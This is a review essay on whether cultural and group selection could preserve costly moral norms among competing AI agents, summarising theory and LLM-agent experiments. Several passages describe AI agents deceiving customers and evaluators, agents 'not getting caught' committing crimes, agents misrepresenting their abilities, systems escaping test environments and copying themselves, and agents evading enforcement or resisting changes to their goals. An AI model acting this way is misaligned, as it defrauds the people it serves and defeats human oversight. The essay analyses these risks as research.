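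Rules of war are harder to explain by competition between groups. *Cultural Network Structure*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, counts the rules of just war among the norms that came mostly from the cultural evolution of groups. Some of these rules could benefit the army that follows them. For example, enemy soldiers surrender sooner if they expect to live, and they may spare prisoners in return. But an army gains neither advantage by sparing prisoners when the enemy is already beaten and cannot retaliate. Countries could agree to punish any army that kills prisoners, but each would prefer to leave the punishing to others, which is the second-order free-rider problem among states. There are also far fewer states than villages for selection to act on.

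Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade shows that a successful group can accept a large loss to protect outsiders. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for 60 years. They attribute the campaign to domestic politics, in which a religious movement that wanted to reform British society held the balance of power between the parties. Britain was rich and had the strongest navy in the world, so it could afford the campaign without falling behind its rivals, but its wealth and power don't explain why people wanted the campaign.

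None of the models described here shows how competition between groups could spread a norm of protecting people who cannot repay, join or harm the group. Such a norm might begin when people extend rules they already apply to one another, and it might last because it requires little of the group or because the group is far ahead of its rivals. Researchers have not tested this explanation against the history of any particular norm in the way they have tested the explanations of monogamy and moralising gods.

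## Whether the same process could work among AI agents

If AI agents become far more capable than people, people may end up as outsiders who cannot repay, join or harm the agents' groups. Models of human groups give little reason to expect that the agents would treat such outsiders well. The models may be more useful for understanding norms among AI agents, such as honesty between programs that trade.

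Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will shape AI agents because it needs only three conditions: agents vary, new versions resemble old ones, and some versions spread faster than others. Companies create these conditions when they adapt agents to different jobs, build each version from the last and imitate whatever sells best. He expects the process to favour selfish agents, meaning those whose behaviour spreads their own designs at the expense of others, intentionally or not.

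One of his examples directly concerns moral constraints. Some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while less responsible ones tell them not to get caught. The two kinds of agent behave alike most of the time, but the second kind can also commit crimes that would be profitable and go unnoticed, so it earns more and other companies copy it.

This holds only if everyone treats the two kinds of agent the same. Suppose each agent gets 100 jobs worth 1 apiece, and one job in 100 offers an extra 10 for an undetected crime. The law-abiding agent earns 100, and the agent willing to commit the crime earns 110. But if clients distrust the second agent and give it only 90 jobs, it earns 99 on average. Akdeniz and van Veelen's argument about the trader who would never cheat then applies to AI agents too, but it requires clients to be able to tell the agents apart before the crime.

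### Whether human mechanisms would protect people

Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms that made humans cooperate and doubts that most of them would protect people from AI agents. Reciprocity lasts only while people have something to offer in return. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and he thinks very capable agents would have as little reason to cooperate with people. Kinship might even lead AI agents to favor one another over people, because they resemble one another far more than they resemble humans.

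His first doubt about group selection is that a mixed group of people and AI agents would last only if it did better than the agents alone. Once people added nothing, groups without them would win. He also expects competition between groups to make members kind to one another and vicious to outsiders, as it seems to have done among chimpanzees. People would probably be the outsiders. Choi and Bowles's simulation of parochial altruism supports this, but only for groups that expand by conquest. Groups of AI agents that grew by attracting customers might do better by treating outsiders well.

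More intelligent agents might also work out that harming people is wrong. Hendrycks replies that this would protect people only if moral truths exist, reason can discover them, they are good for people, and the agents act on them. An agent that concluded it should maximise total pleasure might replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy. The Turkana offer some support for his doubt about whether agents would act on what they know. They forbid raids on one another, so they presumably understand what a raid does to its victims, but they still raid their neighbours.

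Hendrycks is more hopeful about incentives, about building something like a conscience into agents, and about coalitions of cooperative agents against exploiters. In the terms used for human groups, he relies on enforcement and internalised norms instead of competition between groups. But punishment can stabilise almost any norm, including one that takes no account of people's interests. A coalition of AI agents could punish cheating among its members very effectively and still do nothing for people, unless somebody made protecting people one of the norms it enforced.

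### Whether AI systems will evolve at all

In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that evolution produces selfish agents only under certain selection pressures, and that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Companies, regulators and customers now select obedient and helpful AI systems, much as farmers selected docile cattle. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

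*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. It reports that even very simple programs reliably evolve cheating, parasitism and deception in ecosystem scenarios. One example is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

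The researchers think breeding will be harder to control with AI systems than it was with cattle. Farmers selected for traits such as milk and fur, which didn't affect their ability to control the animals, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might affect theirs. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, also reports their warning that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics have selected for resistant bacteria.

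In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. Müller and colleagues had also objected that many users, hobbyists and competitors now copy and modify AI systems, which looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders, whose different tastes made it less likely that every lineage would develop the same traits. He adds that developers retrain a model when it seems deceptive, so deception makes a model less likely to spread.

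In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues point out that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and may never see a rare but catastrophic failure in testing. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but think the abilities could let uncontrolled evolution begin.

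In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that people bred dogs by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He also argues that present models don't deceive in the biological sense, because a model's future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. A reader objected that a system running on OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is good evidence that human control is incomplete, but it would show that selection had begun only if the escaped agents had left more copies than others and those copies had inherited whatever helped them escape.

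Others have tried to make the dispute more precise. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to apply without measurable thresholds, so they want regulators to assess whether the whole system around a model can now evolve. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, complain that both sides argue mostly in the abstract. They count Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao among those who warn of uncontrolled evolution, though the title of Ramsey and Tao's 2026 article, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*, contradicts Hendrycks's explanation of the danger.

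The survival of costly norms depends less on whether humans do the selecting than on what they can see when they do it. A company that copies its rival's most profitable agent also copies that agent's norms, which is a form of payoff-biased imitation. If customers notice and dislike dishonesty, such copying favours honest agents. If the company sees only the profits, it may remove a norm without intending to. Similarly, in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, charging agents for the length of their answers also made the answers less accurate. Retraining likewise removes only the deception that developers detect.

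The effects of domestication may also outlast it. Another reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still behave more like dogs than like wolves, because earlier breeding limits what their descendants can become. Similarly, AI agents that escaped human control might keep their trained norms for a while. But they could go through many generations in a year, so this lasting effect would give people much less time than it has with dogs.

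### Digital minds and stronger selection

The economist Robin Hanson thinks competition among human cultures has become too weak. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that people cannot easily try out new norms alone, because their associates have to share them. Better norms therefore spread mainly when whole cultures succeed or fail. He sees less variety among cultures than there was a few centuries ago, weaker selection between them and faster change inside each one. He suspects norms are drifting in directions that harm the societies that hold them, and gives falling fertility as an example.

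Hanson then asks whether digital minds (human-level AIs or computer emulations of human brains) would have the same problem. He expects them to face much stronger selection. If the law allowed it, people could make new digital minds faster than the economy grew, and wages would fall to subsistence. Poverty, disease and war could then destroy digital cultures as they once destroyed human ones.

He is less sure about cultural variety. Easy communication would push digital minds towards a single world culture, but groups might also handle the change from biological to digital life differently. If digital minds inherit our mixture of reluctance to change and admiration for people who change their culture, he sees no reason for cultural drift to differ much relative to the faster pace of everything else. Human control could prevent digital minds from forming separate cultures, which he considers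 a drawback of efforts to make AI safe.

A commenter suggested that disease and poverty might be easy to prevent in a virtual world. Disease might be, but a digital mind that could not pay for its computing would still stop running, so Hanson's main point holds. Another argued that digital minds would also worry about drift. If it is very hard to give an AI the right values, an AI should hesitate to build a better successor that might not share its values. This would slow down an AI that cared about preserving its values, but a competitor that did not care could go ahead.

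A more serious problem is that stronger selection does not necessarily help costly norms. In the earlier example of two groups, cooperation spread if F_ST was above 0.2. If harsher competition makes every difference in success matter ten times as much, the group's gain rises from 4 to 40 and the individual's cost from 1 to 10, but cooperation still needs the same F_ST because the ratio has not changed. Stronger selection makes a norm spread or disappear sooner, but which happens depends on how much groups differ, and Hanson leaves that question open.

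### Norms as policy

The strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage in competition, because they can gather resources by the same methods as anyone else and differ only in how they use them. Similarly, a goal-stable agent, which can keep its final values unchanged in itself, its copies and its successors, could adopt a norm such as keeping promises because the norm helps it get what it values. Competition could then change which norms such agents follow without changing their values.

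A moral constraint doesn't fit this assumption well. An agent that values never lying cannot use a liar's methods without giving up part of what it values. Good values may bring other burdens, such as protecting vulnerable people from attack or making sure that successors keep the same values. When competition leaves everyone worse off, as in an arms race, the rivals can all gain by agreeing to stop. But a rival that profits from lying has no reason to agree to honesty. Someone would have to prevent it from competing by lying, and anyone strong enough to do so could also misuse that power.

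A norm that an agent follows only because it serves the agent's other goals also lasts only as long as it serves them. An agent that treated people well because they controlled its electricity supply would have no reason to continue once it had its own supply. Life under enforced norms may have changed human instincts, as the "tribal social instincts" hypothesis holds, but an agent that acts to preserve its goals would prevent such a change in itself.

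Such an agent might still choose to bind itself, like the trader who would never cheat, if other agents could inspect its code and confirm the commitment. Its policy would then be a real constraint, but it would protect only those whose trust was useful to the agent.

### How far the conditions match

#### Variation between groups

Groups of AI agents could differ much more than human groups do, because agents that run on the same model start with the same training. But agents from different companies may work together, so a group may include agents that run on different models. Suppose half of all agents run on a model that keeps a norm and half on a model that doesn't. If each team uses only one model, F_ST is 1. If half the teams are 80% norm-keepers and the other half are 20%, F_ST is 0.36, as in the example of two groups. If every team contains equal numbers of both, F_ST is 0.

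Developers may also make their models more alike by learning from the same data and imitating one another's products. Users, however, make agents more varied. As Hendrycks points out, companies give agents different goals and restrictions, so two agents with the same underlying model may follow different norms. But if agents with different instructions often have to work together, much of this variation will be within groups.

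#### Faithful transmission

A computer can copy an agent exactly, and a company can instruct an agent as soon as it joins. Both would make it easier for groups of AI agents to stay different from one another while exchanging members, with less need for conformism or punishment.

A developer or an AI, however, may completely redesign a new model. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) represents this as a branching tree of programs, in which each program designs its successors and humans decide how much computing power each line of descent receives. Without further assumptions, success need not increase from one generation to the next, because a program might design a worse successor, which designs a worse one still. But if success has an upper limit, and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy that keeps reproducing itself,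 the population converges on the most successful programs it can reach.

Copying therefore makes norms more durable, but it also makes selection more effective, and selection may work against the norm. Harris shows that if AIs can gain computing power by deceiving human evaluators as well as through real ability, evolution will favour both. He suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. This would make evaluators harder to fool, but it would not favour a moral constraint unless the tasks measured whether agents kept it.

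His theory also suggests how honesty might win. A lineage's long-run growth depends on its growth rates multiplied together across generations, rather than on their simple average. Suppose honest agents double their numbers every generation, while cheats alternate between tripling theirs and, once others find them out, not growing at all. The simple average is 2 for both, but after ten generations one honest agent has 1,024 descendants and one cheat has 243. Harris's model leaves out communication between AIs and any adjustment to one another's behaviour, so it cannot show whether other agents would find the cheats out.

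Norms may also change too fast for selection to act on any one of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that developers can retrain agents or rewrite their software, and that agents can pass on vast amounts of information quickly. If a company rewrote its agents' instructions every week and failed after five years, its failure would be weak evidence about most of the 260 versions it had used. As with human norms that change quickly, competition would have to work mainly through imitation.

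#### Cheap punishment

AI agents could enforce norms with very little effort. When people rely on gossip, refusing to deal with offenders becomes harder as the group grows. AI agents need not have this problem, because they can keep complete records of what others have done and share them instantly.

A human offender has one body and usually one reputation, but an AI agent might return under a new name, and deleting one copy in a thousand may hardly affect whoever runs the others. To be effective, punishment would have to reach the model's owner or the whole line of copies, and the owner may be more powerful than the punishers.

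Detection also matters. In the group of 50 described earlier, a violator whom nobody catches earns 4.9, compared with 4.0 for a member who complies, and punishment by the whole group takes 4.9 away from a violator. Violators therefore do better on average than members who comply if fewer than about 18% of violations are detected. If agents that are good at concealment get caught only 10% of the time, they earn about 4.4, and the group will copy them. Imperfect enforcement then selects for agents that can evade it, which is the problem Müller and colleagues describe. A group could use other AI agents to look for violations, and those agents would improve too. Boudry compares this to the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without either side winning permanently.

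#### Rough equality of power

Punishment works among humans partly because even the strongest person is vulnerable to several others acting together. In the group of 50, each of the 49 punishers takes 0.1 from a violator. An AI agent strong enough to lose only 0.01 to each of them would lose 0.49 in total, less than the 0.9 it gained by violating the norm. Punishment would then deter everyone except the strongest, and if others copied the most successful agent, the norm would soon disappear.

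AI agents may differ in power much more than people do, because an owner can give one agent a thousand times as much computing power as another. But agents that run on the same model have similar abilities, and many weaker agents might restrain a strong one if they could coordinate. People would have more trouble restraining a strong agent, and as AI agents became more capable, people would increasingly need other AI agents to enforce norms for them. Those agents would also need a reason to keep their norms.

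#### Dependence on the group

A forager expelled from his camp may die, so the threat of exclusion can keep him honest. Hendrycks observes that selfish people still depend heavily on others, while AI agents might eventually depend on nobody. An agent able to copy itself and learn any job could replace a group that expelled it.

At present AI agents depend on people for electricity, computer chips and permission to run. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) suggests that as humans and AI come to depend more on each other, they could become a single unit on which selection acts. Groups in which people and AI agents treated each other well would then outcompete other groups, as Darwin thought loyal tribes did. This would last only while each side needed the other. If AI agents could do everything people do at a lower cost, a group that did without people would have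 an advantage, which is Hendrycks's objection to relying on group selection. Laws that kept people in control of electricity and computing would prolong the dependence, but AI agents would have a reason to evade them.

#### Many rival groups

A norm that slightly improves a group's chances will spread reliably only if there are many contests. Suppose 500 groups with such a norm each compete against a different group without it, and the norm gives them a 55% chance of winning. About 275 of the 500 winners will have the norm, and chance will seldom change that number by more than about 20. But if only eight groups compete in a knockout and one of them has the norm, that group will win all three of its contests 17% of the time, compared with 12.5% if the norm gave no advantage.

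Only a few companies train the most capable models, so the norms they build into those models have few competitors. Norms that users add through instructions have many more, because many businesses can each try their own. Selection between groups may therefore work better on small rules about how agents cooperate than on a model's basic values.

A constraint that competition would otherwise remove may be easier to keep when there are few groups, because a handful of developers can agree on rules and monitor one another more easily than thousands can. But with few groups, each failure also matters more. Human groups have tried bad norms many times, and their neighbours survived to do better. If a few AI systems ran much of the world's economy, people might not survive the kind of failure that eliminates a bad norm.

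### A group of exact copies

The following example is this reference's own reasoning and does not come from a published model. Several companies each run 50 exact copies of one agent. In some companies, every copy always contributes to a common project, and in the others, none ever does. With the same payoffs as in the human group of 50, each copy earns 4 in the contributing companies and 0 in the others.

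F_ST is 1 here. A contributing group contains no defector for the others to imitate, so there is no variation within the group for selection to act on. The norm can spread without punishment if it brings the group any gain at all. Small errors would make little difference. If 1% of the copies in each group behaved like those in the other kind of group, and passed that behavior on, F_ST would still be 0.96, and the group's gain would need to be only about 4% of the individual's cost.

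A copy that aimed only to raise its own earnings would still have reason to defect. But if every copy reasoned this way, none would contribute, and their company would lose to one whose copies did. Selection would then favour designs that cooperate with their own copies. In this respect, AI agents could keep a costly norm much more easily than people can.

A constraint that costs the whole group has no such advantage. Suppose one company's agents never deceive outsiders, and this reduces the growth of the group by 1% a round compared with its rivals. All the copies keep the constraint faithfully, so nothing undermines it from within, but the company falls behind. If such companies begin with half of the market and their relative growth is $1-s$, their share after $t$ rounds is

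$$\frac{(1-s)^t}{1+(1-s)^t}$$

The table shows how long the share takes to fall from 50% to 10% if a round lasts a week or a human generation.

| Cost to the group per round | Rounds | If a round is a week | If a round is 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,197 | 42 years | 55,000 years |
| 1% | 219 | 4 years | 5,500 years |
| 10% | 21 | 5 months | 525 years |

AI companies could therefore remove a slightly harmful norm within a few years, while human groups might keep it for thousands of years. Companies that keep the norm can lose market share and still add agents if the whole market grows faster than they fall behind. But if computing power is limited, they will eventually shrink.

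The constraint could survive if honesty attracted enough customers to cover its cost, or if a company was so far ahead that it could afford the loss, as Britain could when it suppressed the slave trade. Otherwise, someone outside the groups would have to make violations expensive. Suppose deception raises a company's income by 1% and regulators detect it in one round out of ten. The fine would have to exceed 10% of a round's income to make deception unprofitable. If the agents learned to hide deception so well that regulators detected it in only one round out of 100, the fine would have to exceed a whole round's income.

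## What experiments with populations of AI agents show

Since 2024, researchers have tested parts of this process on language model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the actions. Simulating ten generations of agents can cost as little as nine cents, so researchers can run the same history several times, which nobody can do with human societies. Most of these experiments test selection among individual agents, which should remove a costly norm unless something protects it.

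### Selection among individual agents

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran one of the earliest of these experiments, described in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents, all using the same model, started with 10 units each and met in pairs for 12 rounds. One agent in each pair could give up some units, and the other received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so the giver could not expect the recipient to repay it. But the giver could see what the recipient had last given to another agent, and what that other agent had given before.

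After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most units survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each wrote its own strategy. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations and ran the whole experiment five times with each of three models. Agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in three of the five runs. In all five GPT-4o runs, later generations finished with slightly fewer units than earlier ones. Cooperation among agents using Gemini 1.5 Flash rose in several runs and then fell sharply.

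Small differences at the start may have determined which of the Claude societies cooperated. In the three that did, agents in the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Similar groups can also settle on opposite norms in Boyd and Richerson's models. However, with only five runs, there is a one in ten chance that the three most generous starts would be the three successes even if starting generosity had no effect. The five societies had no contact with each other, so the cooperative ones could not grow at the expense of the others.

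It is unclear how much of the change came from selection. New agents using Claude were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while those using GPT-4o were often less generous. If Claude tends to make strategies more generous when rewriting them, generosity would have risen even if the survivors had been chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not rule this out.

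In another version, an agent could spend units to take twice as many away from its partner. This seemed to help the Claude societies somewhat, made little difference to GPT-4o, and badly hurt Gemini, whose agents punished in 14% of encounters. Claude's agents punished in 0.06%. The threat of punishment may have been enough to make them more generous, but the runs varied so much that the improvement could also be chance. Even without this option, agents could enforce a norm by refusing to give to the ungenerous, as in Panchanathan and Boyd's model. Cooperation rose less when agents could see only the recipient's own last gift.

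#### Hundreds of agents without punishment or reputation

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied a much larger population of agents that could not punish one another or learn one another's reputations. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write either collective-minded or selfish strategies for three games. The model that wrote each strategy then turned it into a short computer program.

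The researchers simulated 512 users, each with one of the models and one of the two attitudes. The users' programs played 20-round games in random groups of four or 64, and saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round. Each user then compared earnings with one other user, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other had earned more. Even the widest possible gap in earnings only raised the chance of copying from 50% to 73%, but the simulation ran for 2,000 generations.

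The first game was a public goods game in which the pot doubled. In the second, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the third, players harvested a shared stock that grew back if they left enough of it. The table shows the average results at the end of 100 runs. Welfare is measured on a scale from 0%, the lowest total the group could earn, to 100%, the highest.

| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
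|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Threshold | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies dominated all three games in groups of 64. Willis and colleagues think group selection probably helped collective strategies in groups of four, because all the members of such a small group sometimes use collective strategies.

The earlier condition for a norm to spread suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Random groups of four have an F_ST of about 0.25, and random groups of 64 about 0.016. For unconditional contributions to spread in the public goods game, the group's gain would have to be more than three times the individual's cost in groups of four and more than 63 times in groups of 64, but the gain only equals the cost. Reciprocity probably helped too. A player who stops contributing in a group of four can make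 the others stop, and so lose their contributions for the remaining rounds, while the others in a group of 64 may hardly notice.

The figures for small groups are also less favourable to cooperation than they look. Users sometimes changed attitude at random, which would have kept the share of collective users at about 50% if attitude had made no difference to earnings. Their share in the public goods game was 40%, so selection was still working against them there. Collective users exceeded 50% only in the shared-stock game, where 84% of users had adopted Gemini. Its strategies kept the stock fairly healthy in groups of four whatever the mix of attitudes, so being selfish may have made little difference.

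Henrich and Boyd would expect these results from payoff-biased imitation without enforcement. The results are not a test of competition between groups, because the groups broke up after every game. The exact results depended on how strongly users responded to differences in earnings, but larger groups carried a greater risk of bad outcomes throughout. Willis and colleagues conclude that large populations of agents will need reputations, communication or limits on what agents may do.

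#### A market that paid for short answers

Pilgrim and colleagues included the control that Vallinder and Hughes did not have. Their market contained 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the instructions given to a model before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for any answer. In one version, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers carried no penalty, but agents paid one unit per token, a piece of text about the length of a short word.

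Agents started with 1,000 units, and the researchers removed any that went bankrupt. Each replacement received a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. In the control, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and gave their replacements instructions copied from randomly chosen agents. Nobody told the agents about payments or bankruptcy, so they could not plan around them.

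Accuracy fell from 37% to 10% where agents paid for the length of their answers. An agent using 309 tokens, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" survived, and by the end the average answer had shrunk to 160 tokens. The agents no longer wrote out their working, so they made more mistakes. Where wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose to 94%.

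In the control, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but the change was not statistically significant over ten runs. If rewording alone had any effect, it probably made agents more accurate, so it is unlikely to explain the fall to 10%. Selection removed accuracy because accuracy was correlated with length. A moral constraint might disappear in the same way if keeping it took extra work, such as checking each payment for fraud. But the experiment measured accuracy, which is an ability, and did not include a norm.

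The market also quickly lost the variety that competition between groups requires. In eight of the ten runs where agents paid for length, the whole final population descended from one founding agent, which never happened in the control.

Pilgrim and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ying and others (2026) that comes closer to testing a moral constraint. Agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions as they went along. They came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Because each agent changed its own behaviour, dishonesty could spread without any agent being replaced.

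### Enforcement among agents

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted the experiment in which people chose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven agents using the same model played 15 rounds, with the same payoffs and ways to reward or punish as in the human version. The researchers ran most models five times, but o1-preview only once.

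| | Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

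The last three models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and they contributed less than the others. Agents using o1-mini contributed less over time, and one explained that, without sanctions, it would earn most by contributing nothing.

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. A reward transfers one token without loss, whereas a punishment uses up one token to destroy three. But rewards make the problem of second-order free riders harder. If each of the seven agents gives one token to every other member in every round, they all break even, but an agent that accepts rewards without giving any gains six tokens a round. Rewarders also have to keep giving tokens even when everyone complies, whereas punishers seldom have to spend any once violations are rare. If agents copied the highest earners,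 rewarding would probably disappear, but the experiment had no such selection.

It is also hard to tell whether sanctions produced the cooperation. Agents using GPT-4o almost never punished, but they always contributed more than five tokens. Their training may have led them both to cooperate and to choose the group with sanctions. Language models may also have been trained on descriptions of this well-known type of game.

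#### A lake without a table of payoffs

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tried to make it harder for models to rely on such knowledge. Their agents fished in a shared lake but had no formula linking their actions to their earnings. Each agent chose how hard to fish, ate a fixed amount and could pay to punish another agent. It saw how some of the others had fared, proposed a rule for the whole group and voted on the proposals. Some agents began with a norm such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and others with a selfish one. A run ended when the fish ran out, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed.

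The researchers then tested three models without the vote, without the information about successful peers, or without both. With neither, societies lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Learning from successful peers alone raised this only to 17.6, while voting alone raised it to 27.1. The published averages imply about 23 rounds for societies with both. Copying successful peers may have done harm because the agent that overfishes does best for a while.

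Voting on a rule resembles what the fishers of Alanya did, and it worked without any competition between groups. This supports the critics' view that people who share a resource can often agree on a norm that suits them all. However, voting helped GPT-4o much less. With voting alone, its societies lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

The evidence about punishment is less direct. Gupta and colleagues first ran their lake simulation with simple programs that followed fixed rules, and these programs used up the fish faster once punishment was disabled. In the tests with language models, the researchers varied voting and copying, not punishment, so it is unclear how much punishment contributed to the agents' cooperation.

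The lake results also don't fully fit the finding that reasoning models cooperate less. When the fish grew back quickly, societies using DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did best and often reached the 50-round limit, while those using GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 usually lasted about 30 rounds. This may be because the games differ. An agent that thinks carefully in a public goods game can see that it earns more by keeping its tokens, but at the lake it can also see that it will starve if the fish run out.

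### Competition and learning between groups

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tests a theory that people cooperate most when they interact repeatedly and their group also has a rival. Two rival teams of three agents played repeated prisoners' dilemmas, and any agent could end a match early and move to another opponent. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator earned nothing. The table shows how often agents cooperated.

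| Opponents | Goal the agents received | Qwen3 14b | Phi-4 | Cogito 14b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, no teams | Highest personal score | 22% | 21% | 50% |
| Other team only | Highest team score | 23% | 13% | 59% |
| Both teams | Highest team and personal score | 32% | 43% | 55% |

For Qwen3 and Phi-4, cooperation was highest in the third condition, as the theory predicts. Most of the increase came from matches between teammates. These two models also cooperated more in the first round of a match, before they had information about their opponent's team. Cogito cooperated most when it played only against the other team. Tonini and Galke suspect that it understood the game less well, since it did worse on questions about the rules and the other player's behaviour.

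The instructions could explain these results even if rivalry had no effect. Two teammates earn 6 points between them if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. An agent that wants the highest team score should cooperate with a teammate even if no other team exists. The second condition had no matches between teammates, so it gave agents less reason to cooperate. Separating the effect of rivalry from that of the instructions would require giving agents the same goals with and without a rival team. Winning had no lasting effect, because no team grew, disappeared or copied the other.

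#### When people learn from other groups

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, simulated learning between groups. Their agents represent people who use AI, and the simulation contains no language models. These people either let AI do most of a creative task or ask it for advice and do the work themselves. In each generation, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person in their group.

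Zhong and colleagues assume that letting AI do the work gives people better results on average but makes their results more alike. Outstanding work then becomes rarer, and the next generation has less to learn from. In one comparison, letting AI do the work halved both the average learning error and the spread of results, while asking it for advice reduced the error by a fifth and the spread by a twentieth. The population in which people asked for advice fell behind at first but overtook the other after 18 generations.

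Asking for advice therefore helps the group, but people who ask do worse in each generation than people who let AI do the work. When everyone could copy everyone else, letting AI do the work took over. Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups. Each person considered copying someone from their own group 85% of the time and someone from the whole population the other 15%. In the run shown in the paper, asking for advice spread through all three groups. But across a wider range of simulations, it spread only when people looked within their own group more than about 90% of the time.

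With three equal groups, 85% means that about one comparison in ten is with an outsider, and 90% means about one in 15, so the groups can learn from one another, but only slowly. If AI companies copied their rivals' most profitable agents every few weeks, the boundaries between companies might be too weak for this process to work. Zhong and colleagues recommend preserving both boundaries between organisations and variety among AI models. Their argument depends on their assumptions about how AI affects learning, and they acknowledge that the model lacks strong empirical support.

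Asking for advice is also not a norm in the sense used here, because nobody in the simulation disapproves of people who let AI do the work. The table shows which parts of the human process each study includes.

| | Groups | Enforcement | Copying the successful | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | One society per run | Refusing to give, and punishment in one version | Yes | Lower-earning half of agents |
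| Willis and colleagues | Random, re-formed for each game | None | Yes | None |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | None | None | Yes, through copied instructions | Bankrupt agents |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Two, with free movement | Rewards and punishment | Possible, since agents saw others' results | None |
| Gupta and colleagues | One | Punishment and a voted rule | Yes | None |
| Tonini and Galke | Two fixed teams | Ending a match | None | None |
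| Zhong and colleagues | Several, with partial borders | None | Yes, within and between groups | None |

None of these seven studies combines enforcement with the replacement of whole groups. A direct test would start with many societies like those of Vallinder and Hughes, some of which had settled on cooperation and others on defection. Successful societies would then divide and replace failed ones, while some agents moved between societies. Researchers could run the test with and without punishment, and add a control that replaced societies at random.

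### Prompts are not values

Even that test would show only what happens to strategies, unless the agents also differed in their values. Vallinder and Hughes told every agent to get as many units as possible, so a generous agent was generous in order to earn more. Willis and colleagues made agents selfish by prompting the model to write a selfish strategy. The same model could also write a collective one, and a user who copied a more successful neighbour changed only the choice of model and the instruction.

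All the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market also used the same unchanged model. Selection could change how the agents' instructions made the model behave, but not what the model had learned in training. These experiments are therefore better evidence about norms that users add through prompts than about constraints that developers train into a model.

To test whether a moral constraint survives competition, researchers could train several versions of a model, some to refuse deception even when it would be profitable. They could then let the versions compete while developers retrained and copied the most profitable ones. They would need tasks in which deception was profitable and neither the other agents nor the developers always detected it. This would take much more work than rewording a prompt, and an agent that recognised the test might behave differently outside it.

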